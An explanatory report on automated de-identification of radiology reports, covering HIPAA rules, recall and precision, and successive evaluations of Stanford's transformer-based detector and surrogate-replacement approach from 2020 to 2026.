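# Curtis Langlotz and the automated de-identification of radiology reports

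## Why radiology reports are hard to share, and how well older tools cleaned them

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of what a medical image shows, what that probably means, and often what to do next. De-identifying a report means removing or replacing the details that identify the patient, so that people outside the patient's care may use it. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, judged doing this by hand prohibitively expensive and error-prone for large collections, which is why researchers write software for it.

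Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, wrote the 2015 handbook *The Radiology Report* and helped build a de-identification system published in 2023. AI researchers need radiology reports because images don't come labeled with what they show, and a radiologist has already described this in the report. *Ensemble Approaches to Recognize Protected Health Information in Radiology Reports* (Horng, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2022) notes that few collections of reports are public, although many collections of radiological images are, and attributes much of this gap to the difficulty of de-identification.

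### What a report contains

Radiology reports have never had one fixed layout. Reformers have long urged radiologists to fill in structured templates, but the idea never became popular. *A New Era of Text Mining in Radiology with Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2024) describes reports as often still freestyle and hard to mine. An American College of Radiology report also identifies inconsistent headers and formats as a problem, according to Health Imaging's *New ACR report identifies 3 pressing concerns when sharing patient imaging data*.

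Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released 227,835 chest X-ray studies from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and described them in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. A stored report at the hospital has up to four parts: an optional addendum, a header with patient information, clinical background copied from the health record, and the main body. The radiologist dictates only the addendum and the body, and the text ends with an electronic signature.

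The header is easy to remove because a program can delete all of it. Johnson and colleagues did that, and also cut the clinical background and the signature. Identifiers in the body are harder to remove because they appear in ordinary sentences. For example, a radiologist might give the date of an earlier scan used for comparison, or name the doctor who took a phone call about an urgent finding.

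The Boston group cleaned what remained with rules that replaced each identifier with three underscores. They checked 2,238 reports by hand and found that the rules had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words. Three were names of doctors or other staff that are also English words, such as Rose. The others were a misspelled name, two mistyped dates and two sets of initials.

This low miss rate, eight in nearly ten thousand, comes from one hospital and one kind of examination, and the most identifying parts of each report had already been removed. It doesn't show how well a tool built on one kind of text works on another, and the Pennsylvania results below are much less reassuring.

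### What US law asks for

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts the use of protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so. De-identification researchers usually use PHI to mean only the identifying details, such as names, dates and record numbers, and this report does the same from here on. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to process a record so that these restrictions no longer apply.

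Safe Harbor works from a list. The hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year (along with ages over 89)
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
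- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. If a note mentions that the patient is a former president of the state university, deleting the name is not enough. Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove doctors' names, but research groups often do.

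The date rule heavily affects radiology reports. "January 1, 2009" has to become "2009", so a report that tracks a lung nodule across three scans in one year no longer shows how fast the nodule grew. Listed identifiers must also be removed from free text if they are recognisable as identifiers. Some are ambiguous, and HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. HHS also says that "Newark, NJ" may stay if it has no clear link to the patient.

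Expert determination replaces the list with a judgement about risk. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that the intended recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, even with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no number for "very small". The risk depends on who receives the data and what they could match it against. By the estimates HHS cites, the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three ZIP digits is unique for about 0.04%.

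HHS states that both methods leave a very small risk of identification. An expert can weigh the chance that a developer's software missed a few identifiers, whereas the guidance specifies no acceptable miss rate for Safe Harbor.

Names are only one of the 18 categories, as a recent case illustrates. In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that staff or others had entered patient data into AI tools for radiology research without patients' permission, Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*. It did not identify the people involved. The data included record numbers, image accession numbers, dates and provider names, but no patient names, addresses or Social Security numbers. The institution still treated this as a breach of its privacy policies, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

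### Counting misses and false alarms

De-identification software splits a report into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and classifies each one as part of an identifier or not. The run of tokens that makes up one identifier is called a span. In "compared with March 3, 2018", the date is one span of several tokens.

Two rates describe how well the software does. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are identifiers. Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 identifiers, and a tool flags 95 items, of which 90 are correct. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, and its precision is 90/95, or 94.7%. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

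F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the harmonic mean of the two rates is 92.3 out of 100. It stays close to the lower rate, so a tool can't score well by flagging every word.

F1 gives equal weight to missed identifiers and to ordinary words wrongly flagged as identifiers, though the consequences are very different. A miss leaves a real identifier in the released text. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), a paper on Stanford's software for clinical notes, treats every miss as a disclosure. Misses also take a lot of work to find afterwards, because somebody has to read text that the software has passed as clean.

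A false alarm damages the record, even though it exposes nobody. If a tool mistakes the "Foley" in "Foley catheter" for a surname and removes it, the reader no longer knows the type of catheter. Posada and colleagues cite a physician review in which most false alarms changed the clinical meaning of the note.

Now suppose a second tool, run on the same 100 identifiers, misses 5 and raises 10 false alarms. It leaks half as many identifiers as the first tool, but its F1 is almost the same, at 92.7. Recall is therefore the first figure to check for privacy, preferably for each type of identifier.

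### The 2020 test at the University of Pennsylvania

By 2020 several de-identification tools were free to download, but their developers had mostly built them for clinical notes, such as those nurses and ward doctors write. Steinkamp, Pomeranz and colleagues tested five of these tools on radiology reports in *Evaluation of Automated Public De-Identification Tools on a Corpus of Radiology Reports* (2020). The senior author was Tessa Cook, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania.

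The group drew 2,503 reports from a large health system with several hospitals, covering January 2012 to January 2019. More than 300 radiologists and trainees had written them. Annotators marked 21 categories of PHI, which comprised the Safe Harbor list plus the names of health workers, hospitals and software. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.938, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The group kept 1,023 reports for testing and used the other 1,480 for training.

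The annotators found 3,528 spans of PHI, of which 2,755 (78%) were dates. Two years later, Horng and colleagues reused the same 1,023 test reports and counted 254,862 tokens, of which 1,461, or about one in 174, belonged to an identifier. More than a third of the reports contained no identifier. Names of patients or family members accounted for only 12 tokens, in 8 reports, and medical record numbers for 11.

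So a tool has to find rare items in a great deal of harmless text, and the most dangerous items are the rarest. Their rarity also means that a program that learns from examples has few to learn from. If patient names were as rare in the training reports as in the test reports, the tools had about a dozen reports from which to learn how patient names appear in radiology text.

The five tools were the MIT de-identification software, the National Library of Medicine's Scrubber, the MITRE Identification Scrubber Toolkit, Emory University's HIDE and NeuroNER. The MIT software, an example of the older approach, looks words up in tables of known names and places, matches patterns such as common date formats, and applies rules of thumb. NeuroNER is a neural network that learns from labelled text.

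The two best learning systems were NeuroNER, with a precision of 94.5%, a recall of 92.6% and an F1 of 93.6, and HIDE, with a precision of 96.6%, a recall of 88.2% and an F1 of 92.2. None of the five tools scored above an F1 of 50 on patient names.

These results are compatible because dates dominate the total. A tool that found every date and nothing else would have a recall of 78% and perfect precision, for an F1 of about 88. An overall score in the low nineties is therefore weak evidence that a tool finds names. The "below 50" result for names is imprecise because it rests on about a dozen tokens, so a few guesses could have changed it considerably. Still, all five tools did poorly on names, the category where a leak does the most harm.

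With a recall of 92.6%, NeuroNER left about 108 of the 1,461 identifying tokens in the text, or roughly one for every nine or ten reports. The test conditions were favourable, because this version had been trained on radiology reports from the same health system.

Horng and colleagues compared the Pennsylvania results with the scores of three tools in those tools' original tests on clinical notes. One of the three, Philter, is rule-based and was not part of the 2020 comparison.

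| Tool | Precision, original notes | Recall, original notes | Precision, radiology reports | Recall, radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT software | 74.9% | 96.7% | 81.7% | 67.6% |
| NeuroNER | 98.8% | 99.4% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Philter | 79.4% | 95.4% | 31.2% | 83.0% |

Recall fell for all three tools, most of all for the MIT software, which went from missing one identifier in thirty to about one in three. Its developers had described it as usable on most free-text medical records, including X-ray reports. Horng and colleagues suggest that radiology reports differ too much from clinical notes in structure and language, and that dates come in too many formats for fixed rules to catch. That seems plausible, though the Boston result shows that rules can do very well on reports from a single source.

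Horng and colleagues also tried combining the three tools, but no combination beat NeuroNER on both recall and precision. When they removed every token that at least one tool had flagged, recall rose to 95.7%, but precision fell to 57.5%. On the test set, those rates work out to removing about 45 more identifying tokens than NeuroNER alone, along with about 950 more harmless ones. When they removed only the tokens that all three tools had flagged, precision reached 99.2%, but recall dropped to 58.5%.

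Steinkamp and colleagues concluded that the field needed better public datasets and better trained models. Three of them, Steinkamp, Jason Adleberg and Cook, later worked with Langlotz on the system described in *Automated deidentification of radiology reports combining transformer and "hide in plain sight" rule-based methods* (Chambon, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The system combines a newer kind of neural network with a way of disguising the identifiers the network misses.

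## The 2023 system: finding identifiers and replacing them

The system of Chambon and colleagues first uses a neural network to label every token in a report as either a type of PHI or ordinary text. A rule-based generator then replaces each span of PHI with a surrogate, a realistic false value of the same type, such as a false date or surname. Better detection reduces leaks, and surrogates make the remaining ones harder to recognise.

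### Labelling the tokens

The network is a transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts these numbers according to the other tokens in the text, so the same word can get different labels in different sentences. For example, it should label "Foley" as a name after "discussed with Dr." but as ordinary text next to "catheter". Chambon and colleagues started from PubMedBERT, a transformer already trained on biomedical text, and fine-tuned it by continuing the training on documents with labelled identifiers.

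A small classification layer on top of the transformer picks the label, as Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, a paper on a later version of the system. For a token with the numbers h, a layer of this kind computes one score per label:

z = Wh + b

W and b are values that the network learns in training. The standard softmax formula turns the score for label k into a probability:

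p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The 2023 model gives each token the most probable label. It has seven labels for protected health information (PHI): dates, patients, health workers, hospitals, ID numbers, phone numbers, and vendors or software products. Ages had no label until 2025.

Many of these tokens are smaller than words because PubMedBERT splits dates, long numbers and unfamiliar names into pieces. For example, "04/22/2022" is several tokens. This is probably why Prakash and colleagues counted 6,386 identifying tokens in the Pennsylvania test reports, where Horng and colleagues counted 1,461. It also means the network can label one part of an identifier correctly and another part incorrectly.

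Stanford tags the published model as "uncased", meaning that it ignores capitalization. The surname "Rose" and the flower name "rose" are therefore identical as input, and the model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words. This removes a useful clue, but it also means that a report typed entirely in capitals is no harder to process.

### The training data

In an interview with Hall (2022) in *Emerging Insights on Improving Radiology Workflows*, Cook, the Pennsylvania radiologist, said one reason to train on radiology text is that identifiers are distributed very differently in radiology reports than in other medical text. The team labelled 999 chest X-ray and CT reports from November 2019 to November 2020, token by token. It added 3,001 X-ray reports and 2,193 medical notes that already had labels, making 6,193 documents from several institutions. About a third of the collection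 was therefore not radiology. The notes may have given the models more patient names to learn from.

The team trained several models on different mixtures of this data and compared them with paired Wilcoxon tests, which check whether one model consistently outperforms another on the same material. Some of these models are public. The team trained Stanford AIMI's *stanford-deidentifier-only-i2b2* only on the i2b2 collections, two public sets of clinical notes with labelled identifiers. Protect AI, a security company, lists a version for augmented radiology reports, *StanfordAIMI / stanford-deidentifier-only-radiology-reports-augmented*, as well as one for radiology reports without augmentation and one for radiology reports plus i2b2 notes.

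Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training documents. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, describe a system with the same two-step design for Dutch medical reports. They ran each labelled report through their surrogate generator and trained on the altered copy as well as the original. The copy contains new names and dates in known positions, so nobody has to label it again. They also had a language model write 50 artificial reports containing rare identifiers, such as bank account numbers.

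### How well it finds identifiers

The best 2023 model had an F1 of 97.9 on radiology reports from a "known" institution and 99.6 on reports from a "new" one. It scored 99.5 on the i2b2 2006 clinical notes and 98.9 on the i2b2 2014 notes. It beat every other tool in the comparison on all four test sets. As a rough measure of progress, NeuroNER had reached 93.6 on the Pennsylvania reports in 2020.

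The known institution was probably the University of Pennsylvania and the new one Stanford. Prakash and colleagues describe the Stanford reports they added in 2025 as coming from a new institution. When they reran the 2023 model on the Pennsylvania reports, it scored 97.7, almost exactly its earlier score for the known institution.

The most likely reason the model did better at a hospital whose reports it was not trained on is that those reports were easier. In the later Stanford test set, about one token in ten belongs to an identifier, compared with one in 42 at Pennsylvania, so there is less harmless text to flag by mistake. Names of hospitals and software products, which are hard to detect, make up about 5% of the identifying tokens at Pennsylvania and under 1% at Stanford. If the 2023 test reports had a similar mix, the score of 99.6 is weak evidence of how well the model would perform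 at a hospital with harder text.

The i2b2 scores are also weaker evidence of this than they look. The team had i2b2 notes available for training, and the best model was probably trained on notes from the same two collections, though not on the test notes.

Chambon and colleagues also report that the model outperformed human labellers on i2b2 2014. People also produce the answer key for such a test, usually after settling their disagreements, so a model can match the key more closely than an individual labeller does. The comparison covers only clinical notes, so it doesn't show that the model beats a careful person on radiology reports.

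The most useful result for privacy is the 99.1% recall at the known institution for the "core" of each span, which is presumably the part that identifies someone. An ordinary token count treats missing "Dr." in "Dr. Michael Chen" the same as missing "Chen", although only the second error leaks a surname.

The Pennsylvania collection averaged 1.4 identifiers per report. At that rate, 100,000 reports would contain about 141,000 identifiers, and the model, with a core recall of 99.1%, would still miss the core of roughly 1,270. Most of these would probably be dates, but some could be names.

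### Hiding the identifiers that the model misses

Most older tools redact identifiers by deleting them or replacing them with a marker. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Dr. Alvarez gave the results to Rose Hensley on March 3, 2018", and the software misses the patient's name.

- **Redacted:** "NAME gave the results to Rose Hensley on DATE."
- **With surrogates:** "Dr. Okafor gave the results to Rose Hensley on June 9, 2016."

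Anyone reading the redacted sentence can see that "Rose Hensley" is real, because redaction doesn't insert false names. In the second sentence, all three details look equally genuine, and a reader who knows that the software inserts surrogates will probably assume that all three are false.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2012) proposed this approach and tested it in a small pilot. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist read 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes that an automated system had de-identified. The results suggested that surrogates can conceal about 90% of the identifiers that the software misses.

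If r is the recall of the software and c the share of leaks that surrogates conceal, the share of identifiers that are either replaced or hidden is:

r + (1 − r) × c

With c at 90%, a tool with a recall of 94% protects 99.4% of identifiers, and one with a recall of 98% protects 99.8%. To reach 99.4% through detection alone, the first tool would have to eliminate nine out of ten misses. *Scalable and Robust Clinical Text De-Identification Tools*, a grant summary for follow-up work listed on KP Researcher Profiles, argues that further small improvements in detection are unlikely to match this gain.

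If the same 90% of the 1,270 leaks above were concealed, a reader could still pick out about 127. This estimate is optimistic because the pilot's result applies to notes with average or high densities of identifying information. Radiology reports have few identifiers, so a missed name often has few replacements around it to disguise it. Carrell and colleagues asked for larger and more rigorous tests.

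The Dutch group has since run a test that included radiology reports. Builtjes and colleagues gave five readers a mixture of fully de-identified reports and reports with leaks, all with surrogates in place. No reader found more than three of the 21 leaked spans, and together they found five. For each reader, at most one in twelve of the spans flagged as leaks was a real leak. This supports the principle for human readers, though with only 21 leaks the true detection rate could be much higher or lower. The test didn't cover attackers who use software to tell real identifiers from surrogates.

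### A report before and after

Prakash and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an invented report on a woman with a persistent cough and chest discomfort. Their version includes the age label that the 2023 model lacked. The network finds eight identifiers, one of each type, and the generator replaces them all:

| Type | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 04/22/2022 | 08/15/2019 |
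| Patient | Jane Smith | Laura Johnson |
| Age | 62-year-old | 59-year-old |
| Record number | 772394 | 459872 |
| Health worker | Dr. Michael Chen | Dr. Emily Patel |
| Hospital | Riverside General Hospital | Bayview Medical Center |
| Phone number | (415) 555-7890 | (312) 444-9238 |
| Software | MediScan Pro | Cliniview DX |

The surrogates keep the format of the originals. The date still has slashes and a four-digit year, and the record number still has six digits. The medical content doesn't change. The patient is still female, and the scan still shows patchy infiltrates in both lungs without fluid around them.

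Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) report in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that the generator draws its replacements from curated lists. They classify it as consistent, meaning that it always replaces the same identifier with the same surrogate. If "Jane Smith" appears three times, each instance becomes "Laura Johnson", and the report still describes one patient. The drawback is that one missed "Jane Smith" stands out among several Laura Johnsons.

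Consistency is harder for dates than for names. A sample report on Stanford's web page for the model dates a chest X-ray "1/1/2020" and later refers to the same X-ray by the date "January 1 2020". If a generator treats these as unrelated strings rather than the same day, the new report will seem to describe two examinations.

### What the surrogates change

A surrogate can alter medical information. Age is the clearest example, because it affects how likely a disease is and what a doctor should do next. Changing 62 to 59 rarely matters much, but in the Dutch group's example a 68-year-old man becomes 55. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove only ages above 89, so most patients' ages don't legally have to be replaced.

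Replacing dates can also change the interval between scans, as the same Dutch example shows. The original report describes no change between a CT scan of November 3, 2023 and one of February 12, 2024. The surrogate dates are May 19, 2023 and September 8, 2024, so a finding that was stable for 101 days appears stable for 478. For something like a lung nodule, more than a year without growth is far more reassuring than three months, so a model trained on such text could learn incorrect associations. The Stanford illustration has only one date, so it doesn't show whether that generator preserves intervals.

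Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves the gaps between them. Callahan, Ashley and colleagues, including Langlotz, describe a separate Stanford repository of patient records that does this in *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023). Its software picks one random shift, s, for each patient. Two scans on days d₁ and d₂ move to d₁ + s and d₂ + s, so the gap is still d₂ − d₁. The software must know which records belong to the same patient. The repository keeps a restricted codebook for this, but a loose batch of reports may not have one.

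Even a correct date shift hides when the exam took place, which can matter for diagnosis. In the Stanford illustration, a report of infiltrates in both lungs moves from April 2022 to August 2019. A reader of the original would consider COVID-19, but the surrogate date is from before the pandemic.

Surrogates also make false alarms harder to notice. If a system mistakes the "Foley" in "Foley catheter" for a person's name, redaction would leave a visible gap, but a surrogate generator might write "Harris catheter", and nothing in the text would reveal the error. Precision therefore matters more when a system uses surrogates.

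For modern models, the main argument for surrogates is privacy. Surrogates are also commonly said to keep text natural enough for training other software, but that benefit looks small for these models in a test by Osborne and colleagues on clinical notes about opioid use. A fine-tuned transformer that extracted medical terms had an F1 of 72.3 on the original notes, 72.3 with consistent surrogates and 73.0 with plain placeholders. Older software was more fragile. In one psychiatry note, a new hospital abbreviation in front of "ER" apparently led a program to count the emergency room as an estrogen receptor, a marker used in breast cancer.

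### The public release

Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) publishes the detection model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where anyone can download it. Its MIT licence allows people to use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence notice. A hospital can therefore run the model on its own computers without sending identifiable reports to an outside company.

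Stanford AIMI's *stanford-deidentifier-base*, the version that Stanford recommends, had about 1.3 million downloads in a month, according to a July 2026 copy of its page. The number of users is probably much smaller, because automated systems can download the same file repeatedly.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) paid for part of the work and hosts the code. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, part of the US National Institutes of Health, funds MIDRC. Stanford AIMI also credits the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, another US government funder.

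The downloadable model performs only the first step, labelling tokens. The surrogate generator is also open source, according to Osborne and colleagues, but a hospital has to run it separately. If the hospital uses only the model and blanks out what it finds, any name the model misses is as conspicuous as it was with the older tools.

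## Later tests: retraining in 2025 and an outside comparison in 2026

In November 2025, Prakash and colleagues, including Chambon, Cook and Langlotz, retrained the de-identification model on far more radiology text and compared it with commercial services. In October 2026, another Stanford team ran the original and retrained versions on general clinical notes, where both scored much lower. The overall score in both papers is a poor guide to how many patients' names would leak.

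### Retraining on Stanford reports

The 2023 model was trained on 6,193 documents. Prakash and colleagues had about 190,000 Stanford reports, nearly all of them chest X-ray reports from the CheXpert Plus collection. They used about 80% of these, containing 3.4 million identifying tokens, for training and the rest for testing.

To label so much text, the team had clinical experts correct the 2023 model's output. This is much faster than labelling from scratch, but a reviewer can easily overlook a name that the model left unmarked. That name then counts as ordinary text in the answer key, so missing it does not lower a model's score. The Stanford scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

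Retraining started from the 2023 model. The team added an eighth label, for ages, to the final layer and kept the learned values for the other seven. For a token whose correct label is y, the training penalty was:

L = −w × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and w is 3 for identifiers and 1 for ordinary text. Missing an identifier is therefore penalised more than a false alarm, which pushes the model towards higher recall.

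The new training data added reports on two types of scan, abdominal-pelvic CT and brain MRI. These reports came only from RadGraph-XL, a collection with 2,000 Stanford reports, so they made up at most about 1% of the total. Prakash and colleagues give no separate scores for them.

On the Pennsylvania reports, overall F1 fell from 97.7 to 97.3. Recall barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.4%, while precision fell from 97.9% to 97.2%. The retrained model found all 25 phone-number tokens and all 164 ID-number tokens, while the older one had missed four and three of them, respectively. However, the retrained model missed about 15 more date tokens. For patient names, both models had a recall of 92.1% on 63 tokens, so each missed five.

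On the Stanford reports, the published F1 rose from 99.3 to 99.6. The second figure is inconsistent with the precision and recall printed beside it, 99.9% and 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and must lie between them, so it should be at least 99.9.

Training on some 150,000 Stanford reports made the model better at Stanford's own text but left its score on Pennsylvania reports about the same. The Pennsylvania result therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Prakash and colleagues that large-scale training improved performance across institutions. Pennsylvania reports were probably also part of the 2023 training data, so neither test shows how the model would do at a third hospital.

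### How dates hide the weak categories

Dates make up about 60% of the identifying tokens in the Stanford test set, and ID numbers another 29%. Patient names account for only 106 of the 854,189 identifying tokens, so missing all of them would lower a model's overall recall by about 0.01 percentage points.

| Type | Tokens | F1, 2023 model | F1, retrained | Recall, 2023 model | Recall, retrained |
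|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 513,473 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9% | 100% |
| ID numbers | 248,096 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Health workers | 67,693 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 16,463 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Vendors and software | 6,950 | 28.3 | 99.2 | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Ages | 1,033 | no label | 98.1 | no label | 97.6% |
| Hospitals | 375 | 26.5 | 88.5 | 69.3% | 85.3% |
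| Patients | 106 | 30.6 | 83.2 | 82.1% | 79.3% |

The 2023 model had an overall F1 of 99.3 on these reports even though its F1 was 30.6 for patient names and 26.5 for hospitals.

The F1 for patient names then rose to 83.2, entirely because false alarms dropped from about 376 tokens to 12. Many of the 376 may have been health workers' names mislabeled as patient names, since the older model failed to label about 540 health-worker tokens correctly. The higher F1 doesn't reflect a gain in privacy, because recall for patient names fell slightly, from 82.1% to 79.3%. The older model missed 19 of the 106 patient-name tokens, and the retrained model missed 22.

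Mislabeling a patient's name as a health worker's is much less serious than missing it, because the generator still replaces the name. Per-category recall counts the error as a miss, however, so the 22 missed tokens are an upper limit on the leaks. Prakash and colleagues don't report how many identifiers received no label, which is the figure a privacy officer would want.

### Fifty surrogate versions and three cloud services

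To test the surrogates, Prakash and colleagues also ran the retrained model on the Pennsylvania reports and replaced everything it flagged with false values. They repeated the replacement to make 50 versions of the collection, each with different false values. Then they ran the model on each version and scored how well it found the surrogates.

The mean F1 was 95.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.8 to 96.0. The narrow interval shows that a new random draw of surrogates makes little difference. It doesn't measure variation between hospitals or sets of reports, because every draw used the same 1,023 reports.

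The team takes the result as evidence that the surrogates are realistic, but the evidence is weak because a model can detect a false name that would look odd to a person. The model was also worse at finding some kinds of surrogate than the originals. Its F1 was 78.9 for surrogate hospitals and 89.2 for real ones, and 86.0 for surrogate ID numbers and 97.0 for real ones. The comparison is rough because the two answer keys differ, but it suggests that the generator's hospital names and ID numbers don't closely resemble real ones.

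This test also cannot detect leaks. If the model misses a real name in the first pass, the name stays in the text but is missing from the answer key. If the model then flags that name in the second pass, it is counted as a false alarm.

Prakash and colleagues then used the first of the 50 versions as a test set to compare the retrained model with services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They used surrogates because sending the real reports would have exposed patients' details to the vendors. The retrained model had an F1 of 96.0, against 75.4 for Amazon, 74.7 for Microsoft and 63.2 for Google.

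This gap probably overstates the model's advantage. The answer key consisted of the surrogates that the authors' own system had inserted, a limitation they acknowledge, so a vendor's software lost points if it found a real identifier that their model had missed. Their model may also have been trained on similar text, because the 2023 team had used synthetic identifiers to enlarge its training data, according to *Agentic Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, a project page by the Stanford team behind the 2026 test.

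The labels are also a problem, because Google and Amazon each use a single label for the names of patients and health workers. Each company's scores for the two groups are identical, with an F1 of 17.1 for Google and 20.7 for Amazon, so these figures can't show how well either service finds patients' names. The team also matched its hospital label to Google's "location" and Amazon's "address", although a hospital's name is not an address.

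The comparison is fairest for dates, because all three vendors have a date label. The retrained model found 99.1% of dates, Microsoft 94.6%, Amazon 91.1% and Google 88.4%. These results support the claim that a model trained on radiology reports does better on such reports than a general service, but the gap is much smaller than in the overall scores.

### The 2026 test on general clinical notes

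The outside test is in the TIDE 2.0 paper by Posada and colleagues, who work in Stanford Medicine's technology department. They present a competing tool, TIDE2-Sentry, and compare it with two models they call "AIMI v1" and "AIMI v2", after the Stanford centre that publishes them.

Their main test set, SHIELD, contains 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 labelled spans. To build it, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026, *SHIELD*) used an algorithm to pick notes covering a wide range of patients, note types and lengths, including nursing notes and instructions for patients. A language model marked likely identifiers, two people checked each note, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

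| Model | Precision, SHIELD | Recall, SHIELD | Precision, i2b2 2014 | Recall, i2b2 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMI v1 | 67% | 72% | 73% | 67% |
| AIMI v2 | 63% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| TIDE2-Sentry | 89% | 88% | 87% | 77% |

According to the team's project page, *Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, AIMI v1 is the 2023 model, *stanford-deidentifier-base*, and AIMI v2 is the 2025 model, *stanford-deidentifier-v2*. The older model therefore did better in this comparison.

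The v2 model has an age label, although the TIDE 2.0 paper states that neither model does. One of the paper's supplementary tables gives v2 a precision of 14% for ages on the i2b2 notes, which could not be calculated if v2 never labelled ages. In the SHIELD paper, Posada and colleagues also report that v2 found 98% of the labelled ages in a set of Stanford radiology reports.

Yet v2 found none of the ages in SHIELD. The two sets of labels probably follow different rules. When the TIDE team ran its own model on the radiology reports, it found 97% of the labelled age tokens but flagged roughly a hundred tokens for every labelled one. Most ages in those reports evidently had no label, perhaps because Safe Harbor covers only ages above 89. If so, the retrained model has learned not to flag ages of 89 or below. That would preserve medical content, but it doesn't fit the published illustration,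 in which a 62-year-old becomes 59.

### Why the scores are so low

Most of the shortfall in recall comes from the scoring, so a recall of 72% does not mean that more than a quarter of the identifiers would leak.

AIMI v1 misses some of the spans because it has no label for three of SHIELD's nine categories: ages, locations and web addresses (which include email addresses). These categories make up 890 of the 10,229 spans, so the missing labels lower the model's recall by about nine percentage points.

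The rule for matching spans matters more. Posada and colleagues count an identifier as found only if the model gives it the right category and marks nearly the same stretch of text:

overlap = characters in both spans / characters in either span ≥ 0.8

SHIELD's labels leave out titles such as "Dr.", while the AIMI models appear to include them, as in the 2025 illustration. If SHIELD's label is "Michael Chen" (12 characters, including the space) and the model marks "Dr. Michael Chen" (16 characters), the overlap is 12/16, or 0.75. This counts as one miss and one false alarm under the scoring rule, even though the model found the whole name and the generator would replace it.

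The SHIELD paper also scores single tokens, which shows how much the rule matters for AIMI v1:

| Type | SHIELD, recall by span | SHIELD, recall by token | i2b2 2014, recall by span | i2b2 2014, recall by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 95% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Health workers | 46% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Patients | 78% | 84% | 56% | 96% |
| Hospitals | 90% | 93% | 87% | 96% |
| ID numbers | 95% | 96% | 81% | 89% |
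| Phone numbers | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Ages, locations, web addresses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Health workers' names account for about half of all the spans AIMI v1 "missed" in SHIELD, though it flagged 98% of the tokens in those names. Its recall by token works out to about 96% over the six categories it covers, the same as TIDE2-Sentry's. Over all nine categories, its recall is about 84%, against 95% for TIDE2-Sentry. The three categories AIMI v1 has no labels for therefore account for almost all of the difference in recall between the two models.

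Even the score of zero for locations may be too low. The project page lists a location recall of 75% for AIMI v1 in an earlier test on Stanford notes. The model has no location label, so the team must have counted another label, most likely "hospital", as a location. The model probably labels many street addresses as hospitals. The generator would then replace the address with a false hospital name, which would make the note less accurate but still protect the patient's privacy.

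The same differences in scoring explain most of the contrast on i2b2 2014, where the 2023 paper reported an F1 of 98.9 and the TIDE 2.0 paper a recall of 67%. The 2023 model had trained on notes from this collection, so unfamiliar text can't be the reason. The 2023 team adapted the i2b2 labels to its own categories and, according to *Agentic Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, counted a whole span as found if the model flagged a single token. The 2026 rule is too strict, but the 2023 rule is too lenient, because a model that flags "Jane" and misses "Smith" still leaves a surname in the text.

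The result for patient names is more reliable. AIMI v1 correctly labelled only 84% of their tokens in SHIELD, and TIDE2-Sentry 90%. Some of the others may have been labelled as health worker names and so still been replaced, but 84% is well below the 92.1% on Pennsylvania radiology reports. The retrained model, AIMI v2, correctly labelled only 76% of the patient-name tokens, and recall for phone numbers fell from 95% to 83%. More training on radiology reports seems to have made the model less suited to other notes.

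The TIDE team had an interest in the outcome, and its setup favoured its own model. TIDE2-Sentry replaced an AIMI model that an early version of TIDE 2.0 had used as its detector. The team trained TIDE2-Sentry on about 13,000 notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had labelled under instructions to leave out "Dr." and "MD", so it learned the boundaries that score well. The two papers give conflicting accounts of whether the team refined those instructions on some of the SHIELD notes. However, the team published the results for every category, noted that the AIMI models had trained on i2b2 2014, and declined to rank the tools on that collection.

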